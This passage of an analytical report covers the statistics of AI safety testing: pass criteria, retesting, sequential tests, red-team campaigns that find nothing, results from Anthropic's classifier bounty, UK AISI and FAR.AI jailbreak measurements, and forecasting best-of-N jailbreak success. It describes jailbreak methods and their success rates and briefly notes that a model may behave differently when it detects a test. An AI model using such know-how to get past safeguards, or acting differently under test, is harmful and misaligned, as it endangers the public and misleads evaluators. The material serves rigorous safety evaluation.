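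A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A precise pass criterion in the framework therefore has legal force, but the penalty also gives the developer a reason to write a vague one.

### Retesting and repairing

Since developers largely set their own criteria, readers need to know how many attempts came before a pass. A system with a 5% chance of passing has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five fresh tests:

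$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$$

If passing a test means having no failures in 299 trials, a system with a failure rate of 1% has a just over 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 tests. Suppose the system takes the test five times and passes once. The five tests together have 1,495 trials and about 15 failures, which is good evidence that the rate is near 1%. A report that includes only the test without failures omits this evidence.

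A developer that expects to need several tests can divide the permitted error among them. With five tests at 1% each, the total risk of wrongly passing is at most 5%, and each test needs 459 trials without a failure instead of 299. This also works if the developer changes the system between tests, as long as each test uses new prompts.

Reusing the old prompts causes a different problem. Suppose the painkiller assistant gives three dangerous answers to 300 questions. The developer trains it to answer those three correctly, sends the same 300 questions again and sees no failures. The developer can't use the rule of three to claim an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, because the training fixed the specific failures found in this sample. If the training changed nothing else, the assistant will fail on new questions almost as often as before.

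The repair may also have worked more broadly, but finding out requires new questions. If the failure rate is still 1%, a fresh sample of 300 questions has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Kaur distinguishes *behavioural safety*, which is refusing particular formulations, from *structural safety*, which is avoiding the underlying harm however someone asks. Rerunning the old prompts provides evidence only of behavioural safety.

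China's standard suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to optimize the model and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but if the official assessment draws on the same questions, it will overstate how safe the model is when asked other people's questions. The appendix calls for monthly updates to the assessment's question banks, which would help if the provider kept the new questions out of training. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain test prompts that developers can't see.

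### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers often test many versions of a system and release the one with the best result. Some of that version's advantage is usually luck. If developers test 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on separate sets of 299 trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If they use the same prompts for all 20, the results tend to agree and the chance is usually lower, but it is still above 5% unless the results agree completely.

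The simplest remedy is to choose the version using one set of data and test it on another. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* develops two alternatives for a filter made from a language model with written instructions. The aim is to find instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit.

The first method, CPS, writes 20 sets of instructions using only training data. It then tests each set on separate data and calculates an upper bound on the share of attacks it misses. Because any of the 20 bounds could be wrong, CPS divides the permitted error probability by 20 (a Bonferroni correction). Among the sets whose bound is within the limit, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

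With this correction, the required number of test attacks grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a limit of 10% missed attacks and 90% confidence, a filter needs to catch 22 attacks out of 22 if it was chosen in advance, or 51 out of 51 if it is one of 20 candidates.

CPS can't improve its candidates after seeing the test results. The second method, CRISP, does so by restricting what the search learns from the test data:

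1. It calculates a bound from the training data, and rejects the instructions if that bound is already above the limit.
2. Otherwise it calculates a bound from the test data. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the search sees only the training bound.
3. If the training bound is too optimistic, the search sees a rounded version of the test result, and the method charges this against a fixed budget.
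4. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

The search can therefore gain only a little information about the individual test examples, and the method's confidence levels account for that. In 12 experiments on prompt injection, with limits of 10%, 20% or 30% on missed attacks, CPS found acceptable instructions in eight and CRISP in all 12. On a further set of examples, no certified filter missed more attacks than its limit allowed.

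A stricter limit on failures meant that more harmless requests were blocked. On one data set, the instructions CRISP found for GPT-4o mini let through 58% of harmless requests with a limit of 10% and 86% with a limit of 30%. Both limits are far above the failure rates that matter for severe harms. The guarantee also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test data, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter.

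### Testing several categories

Testing 20 categories of harm creates a similar problem if the developer reports each result separately. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in every category. With 299 trials in each, about one category will pass by luck, and the developer may announce that it is safe. For all such claims to be correct with 95% confidence, each category can have only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. This requires 597 failure-free trials in each category, about twice as many.

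The correction isn't necessary if the system passes only when all 20 categories pass. If even one category has a failure rate of 1%, that category passes its test at most 5% of the time, so the whole system also passes at most 5% of the time.

A good system can easily fail if it must pass in every category. If the true failure rate is 0.1% in each of 20 categories, a system has only a 0.25% chance of completing 299 trials in each with no failures. Under the plan that allows up to two failures in 628 trials, its chance of passing all 20 categories is 59%. A developer that wants to test many categories therefore has to allow some failures in each or accept that nearly every system will fail.

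### Stopping a test early

A tester following a fixed plan may have to finish the test even if five failures in the first 100 trials have already decided the verdict. Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The best-known one, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, uses the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the unsafe failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of the unsafe rate to the acceptable one starts at 1. Each trial without a failure multiplies it by $0.99/0.999$, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by $0.01/0.001$, or 10. The tester passes the system when the ratio falls to 1/20 and fails it when the ratio reaches 20.

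With no failures, the system passes after 332 trials. One failure delays the pass to trial 587. Two failures delay it to trial 842, unless both occur in the first 179 trials, in which case the system fails.

Checking after every trial keeps the risk of passing the unsafe system to at most 1/20, because the test gives a pass only when the sequence of results is at most a twentieth as probable for the unsafe system as for the acceptable one. The probabilities of all sequences that end in a pass add up to at most 1 for the acceptable system, so they add up to at most 1/20 for the unsafe one. The same argument limits the risk of failing an acceptable system.

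This test needs an average of about 420 trials for a system with a failure rate of 0.1% and about 250 for one with a failure rate of 1%. A fixed-length plan with similar error rates needs 628. Systems with failure rates between 0.1% and 1% need more trials on average. A tester can set a maximum number of trials and fail any system that reaches it without a verdict. This doesn't increase the risk of passing an unsafe system.

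Wald's test produces a pass-or-fail decision but no estimate of the failure rate. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every trial, and at 95% confidence, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The tester can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest interval. An ordinary 95% interval lacks this guarantee because its 5% risk of error applies to one sample size chosen in advance.

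This makes the interval wider. One common construction compares each possible rate with a weighted average of the alternatives and rejects that rate once the results are 20 times more probable under the average. If rates around one in 300 get the most weight, the upper limit after 299 clean trials is 1.2% instead of 1.0%, and it takes 380 clean trials to reach 1%.

Sequential methods don't solve the problem of choosing among many versions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization* points out that they are designed for a fixed question with new data arriving, whereas CRISP is designed for testing new candidates on the same data. A tester who keeps trying new versions on the same prompts needs the kind of protection CRISP offers, even if each test is sequential.

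### What a report of a pass should contain

The word "passed" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. Kaur proposes completing a 22-field template for each category of harm. The table fills in the main fields for the painkiller assistant, assuming one failure in 628 trials.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | A daily dose above the label's maximum; users ask in good faith |
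| Source of the prompts | Random questions from the company's log |
| Trial | One question with one response |
| Criterion, fixed in advance | At most two failures in 628 trials |
| Result | One failure |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.75% at 95% confidence |
| Dependence between trials | No question repeated; similar questions counted |
| How often the procedure finds the failure in a system known to have it | Measured rate and the system used |
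| Likelihood ratio | 0.034, for rates of 1% and 0.1% |
| Claim | The rate among logged questions is below 1% |

Other fields cover how closely the prompts resemble real use, whether rewording them changes the result, and how the system does against kinds of attack that the developer held back. A developer that hasn't run such tests would have to start, so Kaur's view that the template mostly involves reporting what laboratories already know seems optimistic for these fields. The template also has no separate field for the grader's error rates, earlier tests or rejected versions, and without these a reader can't tell an honest pass from the best of 20 attempts.

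Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents found only one harm rate reported with both counts. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the finding may not describe current practice. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register the categories, sampling method and decision rule before the test, so that nobody can adjust the criterion to fit the result.

### How the costs of error set the threshold

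The usual 5% risk of passing an unsafe system is only a convention. Kaur instead derives the threshold from the stakes and from $O_0$, the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe system costs $L$ times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, release has the lower expected cost when the test brings those odds down to $1/L$ or lower. The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ must therefore satisfy

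$$\Lambda\le\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

The table applies this to the 628-trial test, with an unsafe rate of 1%, an acceptable rate of 0.1%, and a 10% probability before the test that the system is unsafe. The last column gives the highest $L$ at which release is still the better choice.

| Failures in 628 trials | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe | Highest $L$ that justifies release |
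|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0034 | 0.04% | 2,600 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.4% | 260 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 4% | 26 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 28% | 2.6 |

The first three results all pass, but they differ greatly as evidence. Passing with two failures lowers the probability that the system is unsafe only from 10% to 4%. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the developer should release after one failure but not after two, so the criterion should have been at most one failure. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the developer should release only after zero failures, and should run more trials to avoid failing too many good systems.

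The calculation considers only two possible failure rates. The losses and prior odds do not come from the test, so Kaur includes both in the template. They matter most when the developer sets its own criterion, because the developer bears most of the loss from a delay, while the public may bear much of the loss from an unsafe release.

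## What a red-team campaign that finds nothing shows

A pass criterion such as no failures in 299 trials suits prompts drawn at random. A red team instead reads each reply, decides what to try next, and may spend weeks on one idea. If it finds nothing, the strength of the evidence that the system is hard to break depends on who searched, for how long, and how likely that search was to find a failure if one existed.

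### Why the campaign is the trial

The exact bounds for a fixed number of trials require that the trials be independent and have the same failure probability. In an adaptive search, each attempt builds on the earlier ones, and later attempts are usually better. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

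Suppose three independent teams each send 10,000 prompts and find nothing. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a comparable team succeeds is

$$1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63$$

This formula doesn't include the number of prompts. Reporting a bound per prompt can make the same evidence sound much safer than reporting one per campaign. A developer might prefer to count 30,000 clean prompts and report an upper bound of 0.01% per prompt, but even if the prompts were independent, a team sending 10,000 of them with a 0.01% chance each would succeed at least once 63% of the time. The chance per campaign is the figure that matters to someone worried about a determined attacker.

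If ten red-team campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 failed campaigns to bring that bound below 5%. These figures assume that the campaigns are independent. If three teams work from the same published attacks, the second and third add little evidence, and the bound is closer to the 95% that a single team would give.

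### When a failed attack is informative

The 63% bound ignores what the tester knows about the teams. A failed attack by a team that breaks nearly every weak system is much better evidence than a failed attack by beginners. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio used for fixed test sets, but with campaigns as the trials. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. After $n$ independent campaigns that find nothing, the ratio is

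$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur expresses the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The table shows how one campaign that finds nothing changes an initial 50% belief that the system is unsafe. The first three rows use Kaur's illustrative rates.

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system | Chance of breaking an acceptable one | Evidence from one failed campaign | Belief afterwards |
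|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.29 bits | 45% |
| 99% | 90% | 3.32 bits | 9% |

In the first row, the team usually succeeds on unsafe systems and seldom on acceptable ones, so its failure is informative. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe failure rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate half that. In the second row, the team succeeds on almost every system, acceptable or not. Even five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits, less than one failed campaign in the first row. Five in a row would fail against an acceptable system less than once in 10,000 times, so a tester who saw this should suspect that the assumed rates are wrong.

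The fourth row describes a weak team that breaks unsafe systems ten times as often as acceptable ones but usually fails against both. One failed campaign cannot reduce the odds that a system is unsafe by more than a factor of $1/(1-q_1)$, so a team that misses half of all unsafe systems can at most halve those odds.

The last row shows that Kaur's advice to look for a large gap between the two rates is a little too simple. The team breaks 90% of acceptable systems, yet when it fails to break a system, that is strong evidence that the system is acceptable, because the team fails ten times as often against acceptable systems as against unsafe ones. However, only one in ten acceptable systems would have this evidence in its favor, so a useful procedure needs a low $q_0$ as well as a high $q_1$.

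### Measuring the red team

To estimate $q_1$, a tester needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the failure. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams find the failure in them. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a campaign that finds nothing resembles the first or the fourth row of the table.

A few control campaigns aren't enough to establish a high success rate. If all five of five campaigns break the control, the 95% lower bound on $q_1$ is only 55%. With $q_0$ at 10%, a failed campaign against the real target might then only halve the odds. Showing with the same confidence that $q_1$ is at least 90% takes 29 successes out of 29.

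The control also has to be about as hard to break as the unsafe systems the tester worries about. Any competent team can get harmful answers from a model with no safeguards, so success there reveals little about the team's chances against a strong defence with one gap. A better control would be an earlier version of the product with a jailbreak that the developer has since fixed and the team doesn't know about. The team should not know which system is the control, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. Kaur adds that a target may behave differently when it detects a test, in which case the team's success rate against the control overstates its chances against the target.

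The other rate, $q_0$, is harder to measure because the tester needs a system known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound instead. If $q_1$ is 90% and the tester is confident only that $q_0$ is below 50%, a campaign that finds nothing still cuts the odds that the system is unacceptable at least fivefold.

### Time and cost to the first break

If a red-team campaign finds nothing in 100 hours, the result shows only that the time to the first break is longer than 100 hours. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Medical researchers handle patients who are still alive at the end of a study in the same way. It would be wrong to treat the system as unbreakable, because the campaign might have succeeded in hour 101.

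In the simplest model, breaks occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour of effort, so the chance of finding none in $H$ hours is $e^{-\lambda H}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound of about $3/H$ on the rate, and a lower bound of about $H/3$ on the average time to a break. A search of 300 hours without a break therefore supports an average of at least about 100 hours. The same calculation works with dollars in place of hours.

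A constant rate is a strong assumption. Searchers learn as they go, which raises the rate, and run out of ideas, which lowers it. Under the model, 100 people working three hours each are equivalent to one person working 300 hours, but in practice the 100 people would never find an attack that takes a week to develop.

### Anthropic's bounty and public test

Anthropic has published both a null result and a break for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to all ten forbidden questions in a set. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs, calibrated against participants'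 self-reported hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, adds the results of a public test in February 2025.

| | Bounty | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over seven days |
| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
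| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| People who got all the answers | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The two results are compatible even if the systems were equally hard to break. If each active participant in the bounty counts as an independent campaign, the upper bound on the chance that a similar person succeeds is 1.6%. At that rate, at least one of 339 people would almost certainly find a universal jailbreak. If the true chance were one in 339, the rate in the public test, 183 people would find nothing 58% of the time. Even an attack that only one person in several hundred can find is a problem for a public product, because once that person shares it, anyone can use it.

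The constant-rate model gives a lower bound of about 1,600 hours on the average time to a break in the bounty. But the timing in the public test doesn't fit a constant rate. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four participants did in the last two. If each success had been equally likely on any day, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Participants had to pass the levels in order, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, so a late surge isn't surprising. If Anthropic had stopped the test after five days, it would have reported another null result.

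The tests also differed in ways that affect the comparison. In the public test, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would not have this feedback. The company also left its filters unchanged during the test, whereas in normal operation it could respond to attacks as they appeared. The bounty's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

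A null result also depends on what counts as a break. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Participants in the bounty did find such jailbreaks. In nine of the 113 reports, the answers to more than six of the ten questions had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no participant got more than six answers, even with several reports combined. They argue that a non-expert building a weapon would need reliable help with nearly every step, which is why they looked for universal jailbreaks. Someone who already knows most of the steps might need only one answer.

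*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming against a newer version of the filters. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. Under the constant-rate model, this supports an average time to a break of at least about 570 hours, a weaker bound than the bounty's because the search was shorter.

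### How long experts take to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has so far had no censored results to interpret, because its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Success therefore doesn't distinguish one system from another, but the time needed to find a jailbreak can. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies says it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

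If each time comes from a single campaign, the 40-fold figure is very uncertain. Under the constant-rate model, two equally robust AI models would produce a ratio of at least 40 in that direction about 2.4% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from roughly 1 to 1,600. Times for the same expert team probably vary less than the constant-rate model assumes, so the improvement is likely real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 40-fold.

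The time needed to break a model also depends on the kind of harm. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few subjects. A null result for biological weapons therefore doesn't show that a model would resist requests involving other harms, such as fraud.

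Testers have still found ways past the safeguards of more recent models within hours. According to the news article *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, the institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, but a configuration problem prevented it from checking OpenAI's fix. Penligent, a security vendor, summarizes OpenAI's system card for the successor, GPT-5.6, in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. The summary says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated those attacks.

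### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures robustness in dollars. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested four leading models with attacks assembled from 67 mostly public building blocks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five subject areas. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half.

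| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The two models that the attacks broke serve as positive controls for the two that they did not. The attacks work on a vulnerable model, since 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. For the two models that held, the upper bound on this share is 0.6%, assuming the attacks are independent. The gap between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance.

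The $14,200 figure is a censored cost. Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to the number of successes and conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would need to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This overstates the result, because the calculation bounds only the average cost. If the average cost were $14,200, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding for less than that and a 5% chance of succeeding for less than about $730. The bound is also identical for models with different prices, although price is part of the formula, so it is best treated as a rough lower bound.

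The result also does not cover most of the possible attacks. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and finding no universal jailbreaks in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with up to 0.3% of all combinations being universal, or about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

Grading errors further weaken the null results. The automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a sample labelled by people. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be scored as working on about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, where the grader missed a third, even an attack that always worked would usually fall short. The error rate must vary between attacks, because the grader found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect the ranking, since the grader missed similar shares of successful attacks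 on Grok and Gemini. But the human-labelled responses from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models included no confirmed jailbreaks, so nobody could measure the grader's miss rate on those models.

The most important limit is that the researchers excluded adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a model without a universal jailbreak in this test "is not certified secure". GPT-5.5 also withstood all 1,500 attacks, yet the UK institute's experts had earlier broken it in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness between the two tests, but a model that withstands prepared attacks could still fail against a short adaptive search.

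### What past discoveries say about the rest

A campaign that finds some failures also provides evidence about the ones it missed. If nearly every new failure is of a kind that testers have seen many times, they have probably found the common kinds. If most kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many more. The Good-Turing method, which Nasr and colleagues used for memorized text, turns this into an estimate. With $N_1$ failure types seen exactly once in $n$ trials, the chance that the next trial shows a new type is approximately

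$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 12 failure types each appear exactly once in 5,000 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial reveals a new type is 12/5,000, or 0.24%. To see why this works, let type $i$ appear in a trial with probability $p_i$. The chance that the next trial reveals a type unseen in the first $n$ is at most $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of types seen exactly once is $\sum_i np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and dividing by $n$ gives almost the same sum.

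The estimate doesn't measure how many unseen types of failure remain or how serious they are. A chance of 0.24% could come from one unseen type with that probability or from 2,400 types, each with a probability of one in a million. If the tester has found no failures, the estimate is zero, which is useless as a safety claim.

Software engineers face the same problem in *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) define *residual risk* as the chance that the next input reveals a bug after a campaign that found none. As an upper bound, they use the chance that the next input reaches code that no earlier input reached. A program reaches new code far more often than it crashes, so testers can estimate this chance even without any crashes. Language models have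 no good equivalent. A tester could sort responses into kinds and count new kinds, but a dangerous answer may look much like a harmless one.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that every trial comes from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption by keeping inputs that reach new code and modifying them, so the chance of finding a given bug rises during the search. Böhme and colleagues found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop testing far too early.

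Red teams cause the same problem and others. Suppose a team finds 12 failure types once each, then repeats each one to confirm it. If the repeats count as trials, no type has appeared exactly once, and the estimate falls from 0.24% to zero even though the system has not changed. Telling a team to avoid known failures inflates the estimate instead, because most types then appear only once.

If 20 independent teams attack a system and eight failure types each appear in only one team's findings, the next comparable team should find about $8/20$, or 0.4, new types on average. This estimate counts campaigns, not individual findings, so it doesn't depend on how often each team repeated its own discoveries. It does require that the teams don't share findings and that the developer doesn't fix the system between campaigns.

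### Why human campaigns are still worth running

A few red-team campaigns that find nothing are weak evidence of safety, but human testers can find failures that no fixed prompt set contains. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's testers examined whether a language model could run scams. The testers connected the model to speech software to build a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A list of harmful requests would not have revealed this risk, because the harm came from combining the model with other tools.

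People also test parts of a product that a prompt set does not. In Anthropic's bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a mistake in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the output as harmful. Testing only whether the filter flagged the right outputs would have missed this. Participants also exposed weaknesses in the grader by getting long or reworded answers that scored well but weren't very useful to an attacker.

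FAR.AI's results are a partial counterexample. The expert's attacks succeeded far more often than random ones, but mostly against the same models and subjects as the random ones. The rank correlation was 0.93 across Grok's and Gemini's results. However, the expert had to choose from the same building blocks as the random search and couldn't adapt to the models' replies, so the expert had little chance to discover anything new.

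When a campaign does find a weakness, the developer can write new prompts that test for it and use them to measure how often it occurs. Fixed tests are much better than red-teaming for this measurement, because the developer can run thousands of independent trials for what a few days of an expert's time would cost.

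## Predicting failures over more attempts and more users

Developers can test far fewer prompts than attackers and users will send after release, so they try to predict failures at that larger scale from their test results. To do so, they need to know how much the per-query failure probability varies between prompts.

### Why one average isn't enough

As with Llama 2, very different patterns of success across requests can produce the same attack success rate (ASR) for a single attempt. With repeated attempts, the ASR rises quickly if all requests have the same chance of success, but much more slowly if some succeed easily and others rarely do.

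Let ASR@N be the ASR when the attacker gets $N$ independent attempts at each request, and let $p$ be a request's per-query failure probability. Then, as in the comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG,

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p)^N\bigr]$$

The easy requests succeed within a few attempts, so any further growth in the success rate depends on the resistant ones. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same formula and shows that this growth depends on how many prompts lie near the safest end of the range.

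Researchers often describe the spread of failure probabilities $p$ across requests with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. A smaller $a$ puts more of the probabilities close to zero. The table compares a beta distribution with $a=0.4$ and $b=4$ to a set of requests that all fail with probability 9.1%, the average of that distribution.

| Attempts per request | ASR with the beta spread | ASR if all requests were equal |
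|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | Almost 100% |

In this spread, the 15% of requests with a probability above 20% account for more than half of the average. Another 30% of requests have a probability below 1%, and 12% of all requests have a probability below 0.1%. We can learn almost nothing about these resistant requests from the average, although they determine the ASR at 1,000 attempts. Using the average in place of the spread overestimates ASR@N unless all requests have the same probability.

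### Forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make these counts most probable under the beta-binomial model, which also describes prompts from the same template.

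When $N$ is large, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly a constant times $N^{-a}$. Dividing the share at $N$ attempts by the share at $n$ removes the constant, which gives SABER's main formula:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^a$$

In the example, 26.4% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. With $a=0.4$, making ten times as many attempts multiplies this share by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.4, leaving 10.5% unbroken. The forecast is therefore that 89.5% of requests will be broken after 1,000 attempts, compared with the exact value of 89.4%.

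A small $a$ means that the ASR grows slowly once attacks have succeeded on the easy requests. (The paper states the opposite at one point, which contradicts its own formula.) In the example, reaching an ASR of 90% takes about 1,200 attempts per request, reaching 95% about 6,600, and reaching 99% about 370,000.

A simpler method would treat each request's observed success rate as its true probability of success. It would then predict that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, and that a request with even one success is almost certain to succeed again in 1,000 attempts. Its forecast of the ASR at 1,000 attempts would therefore be almost the same as the ASR observed at 100.

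Feng and colleagues used this simpler method as their baseline. They tested 159 requests from HarmBench with all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two graders. These are four of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

| Attack | Grader | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast | Actual ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation | HarmBench classifier | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
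| Text augmentation | LLM classifier | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Over all 12 combinations, SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the individual results average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

The errors are larger relative to the share of requests that remain unbroken. For text augmentation with the LLM classifier, SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts, and 11.4% did. Nine of the 12 forecasts underestimated the ASR, which is dangerous because it can make a developer think a model is safer than it is. The ASR at 1,000 attempts was at least 72% in every combination, so the test doesn't show how well SABER works on a model that attacks rarely break. If no attempt on any request succeeds, the best fit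 is a probability of zero for every request, and SABER has nothing to extrapolate.

SABER can also provide a confidence interval based on the uncertainty in $a$. In the example, if $a$ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would range from 87% to 92%. This interval assumes that the beta distribution is the right shape, and it doesn't include the sampling error in the ASR at 100 attempts.

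Testers can usually improve the fit more by adding requests than by adding attempts. In a simulation with 159 requests and the same spread as in the example, 50 attempts per request gave estimates of $a$ and $b$ almost as good as 1,000 did, while adding requests kept improving them. Testers would need more attempts per request for a model with much rarer failures, because most requests would otherwise show no successes.

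### Rankings that reverse

An attack that is weaker than others on a single attempt can still be the most effective over many. Text augmentation randomly changes letters or capitalization in the request, while ADV-LLM uses a model trained to write text that gets past safeguards. ADV-LLM had the higher attack success rate (ASR) with a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but text augmentation had the higher ASR by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, text augmentation's ASR was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

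The baseline forecasts are almost identical to the ASRs at 100 attempts, so the table also shows how the gap widened. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM broke about a third of the requests it had not yet broken, while text augmentation broke about two-thirds. A developer who used a single-attempt test to choose which attack to defend against would have picked the wrong one for an attacker who makes many attempts.

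### When the fitted shape is wrong

A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so SABER predicts that the ASR will eventually reach 100%. But a particular attack may never succeed on some requests, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests has exactly zero chance of success, so the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. With only 100 attempts, testers can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in 100,000, yet the two lead to very different forecasts for a million attempts.

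*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied SABER's model to another attack and found that the model fitted the results badly. Some harmful behaviours succeeded on nearly every attempt, and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. The paper added a group of behaviours with zero probability of success to the model, but its tests stopped at 100 attempts, so it could not check forecasts beyond that number.

The exponent $a$ may also change as the number of attempts grows. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that probabilities across requests follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution. The share of unbroken requests then falls faster than a fixed exponent would predict. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the exponent rises from about 0.5 at 100 attempts to about 1.5 at 10,000, and the share of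 unbroken requests falls from about 37% to about 0.4%. If the exponent stayed at 0.5, 3.7% would still be unbroken at 10,000 attempts.

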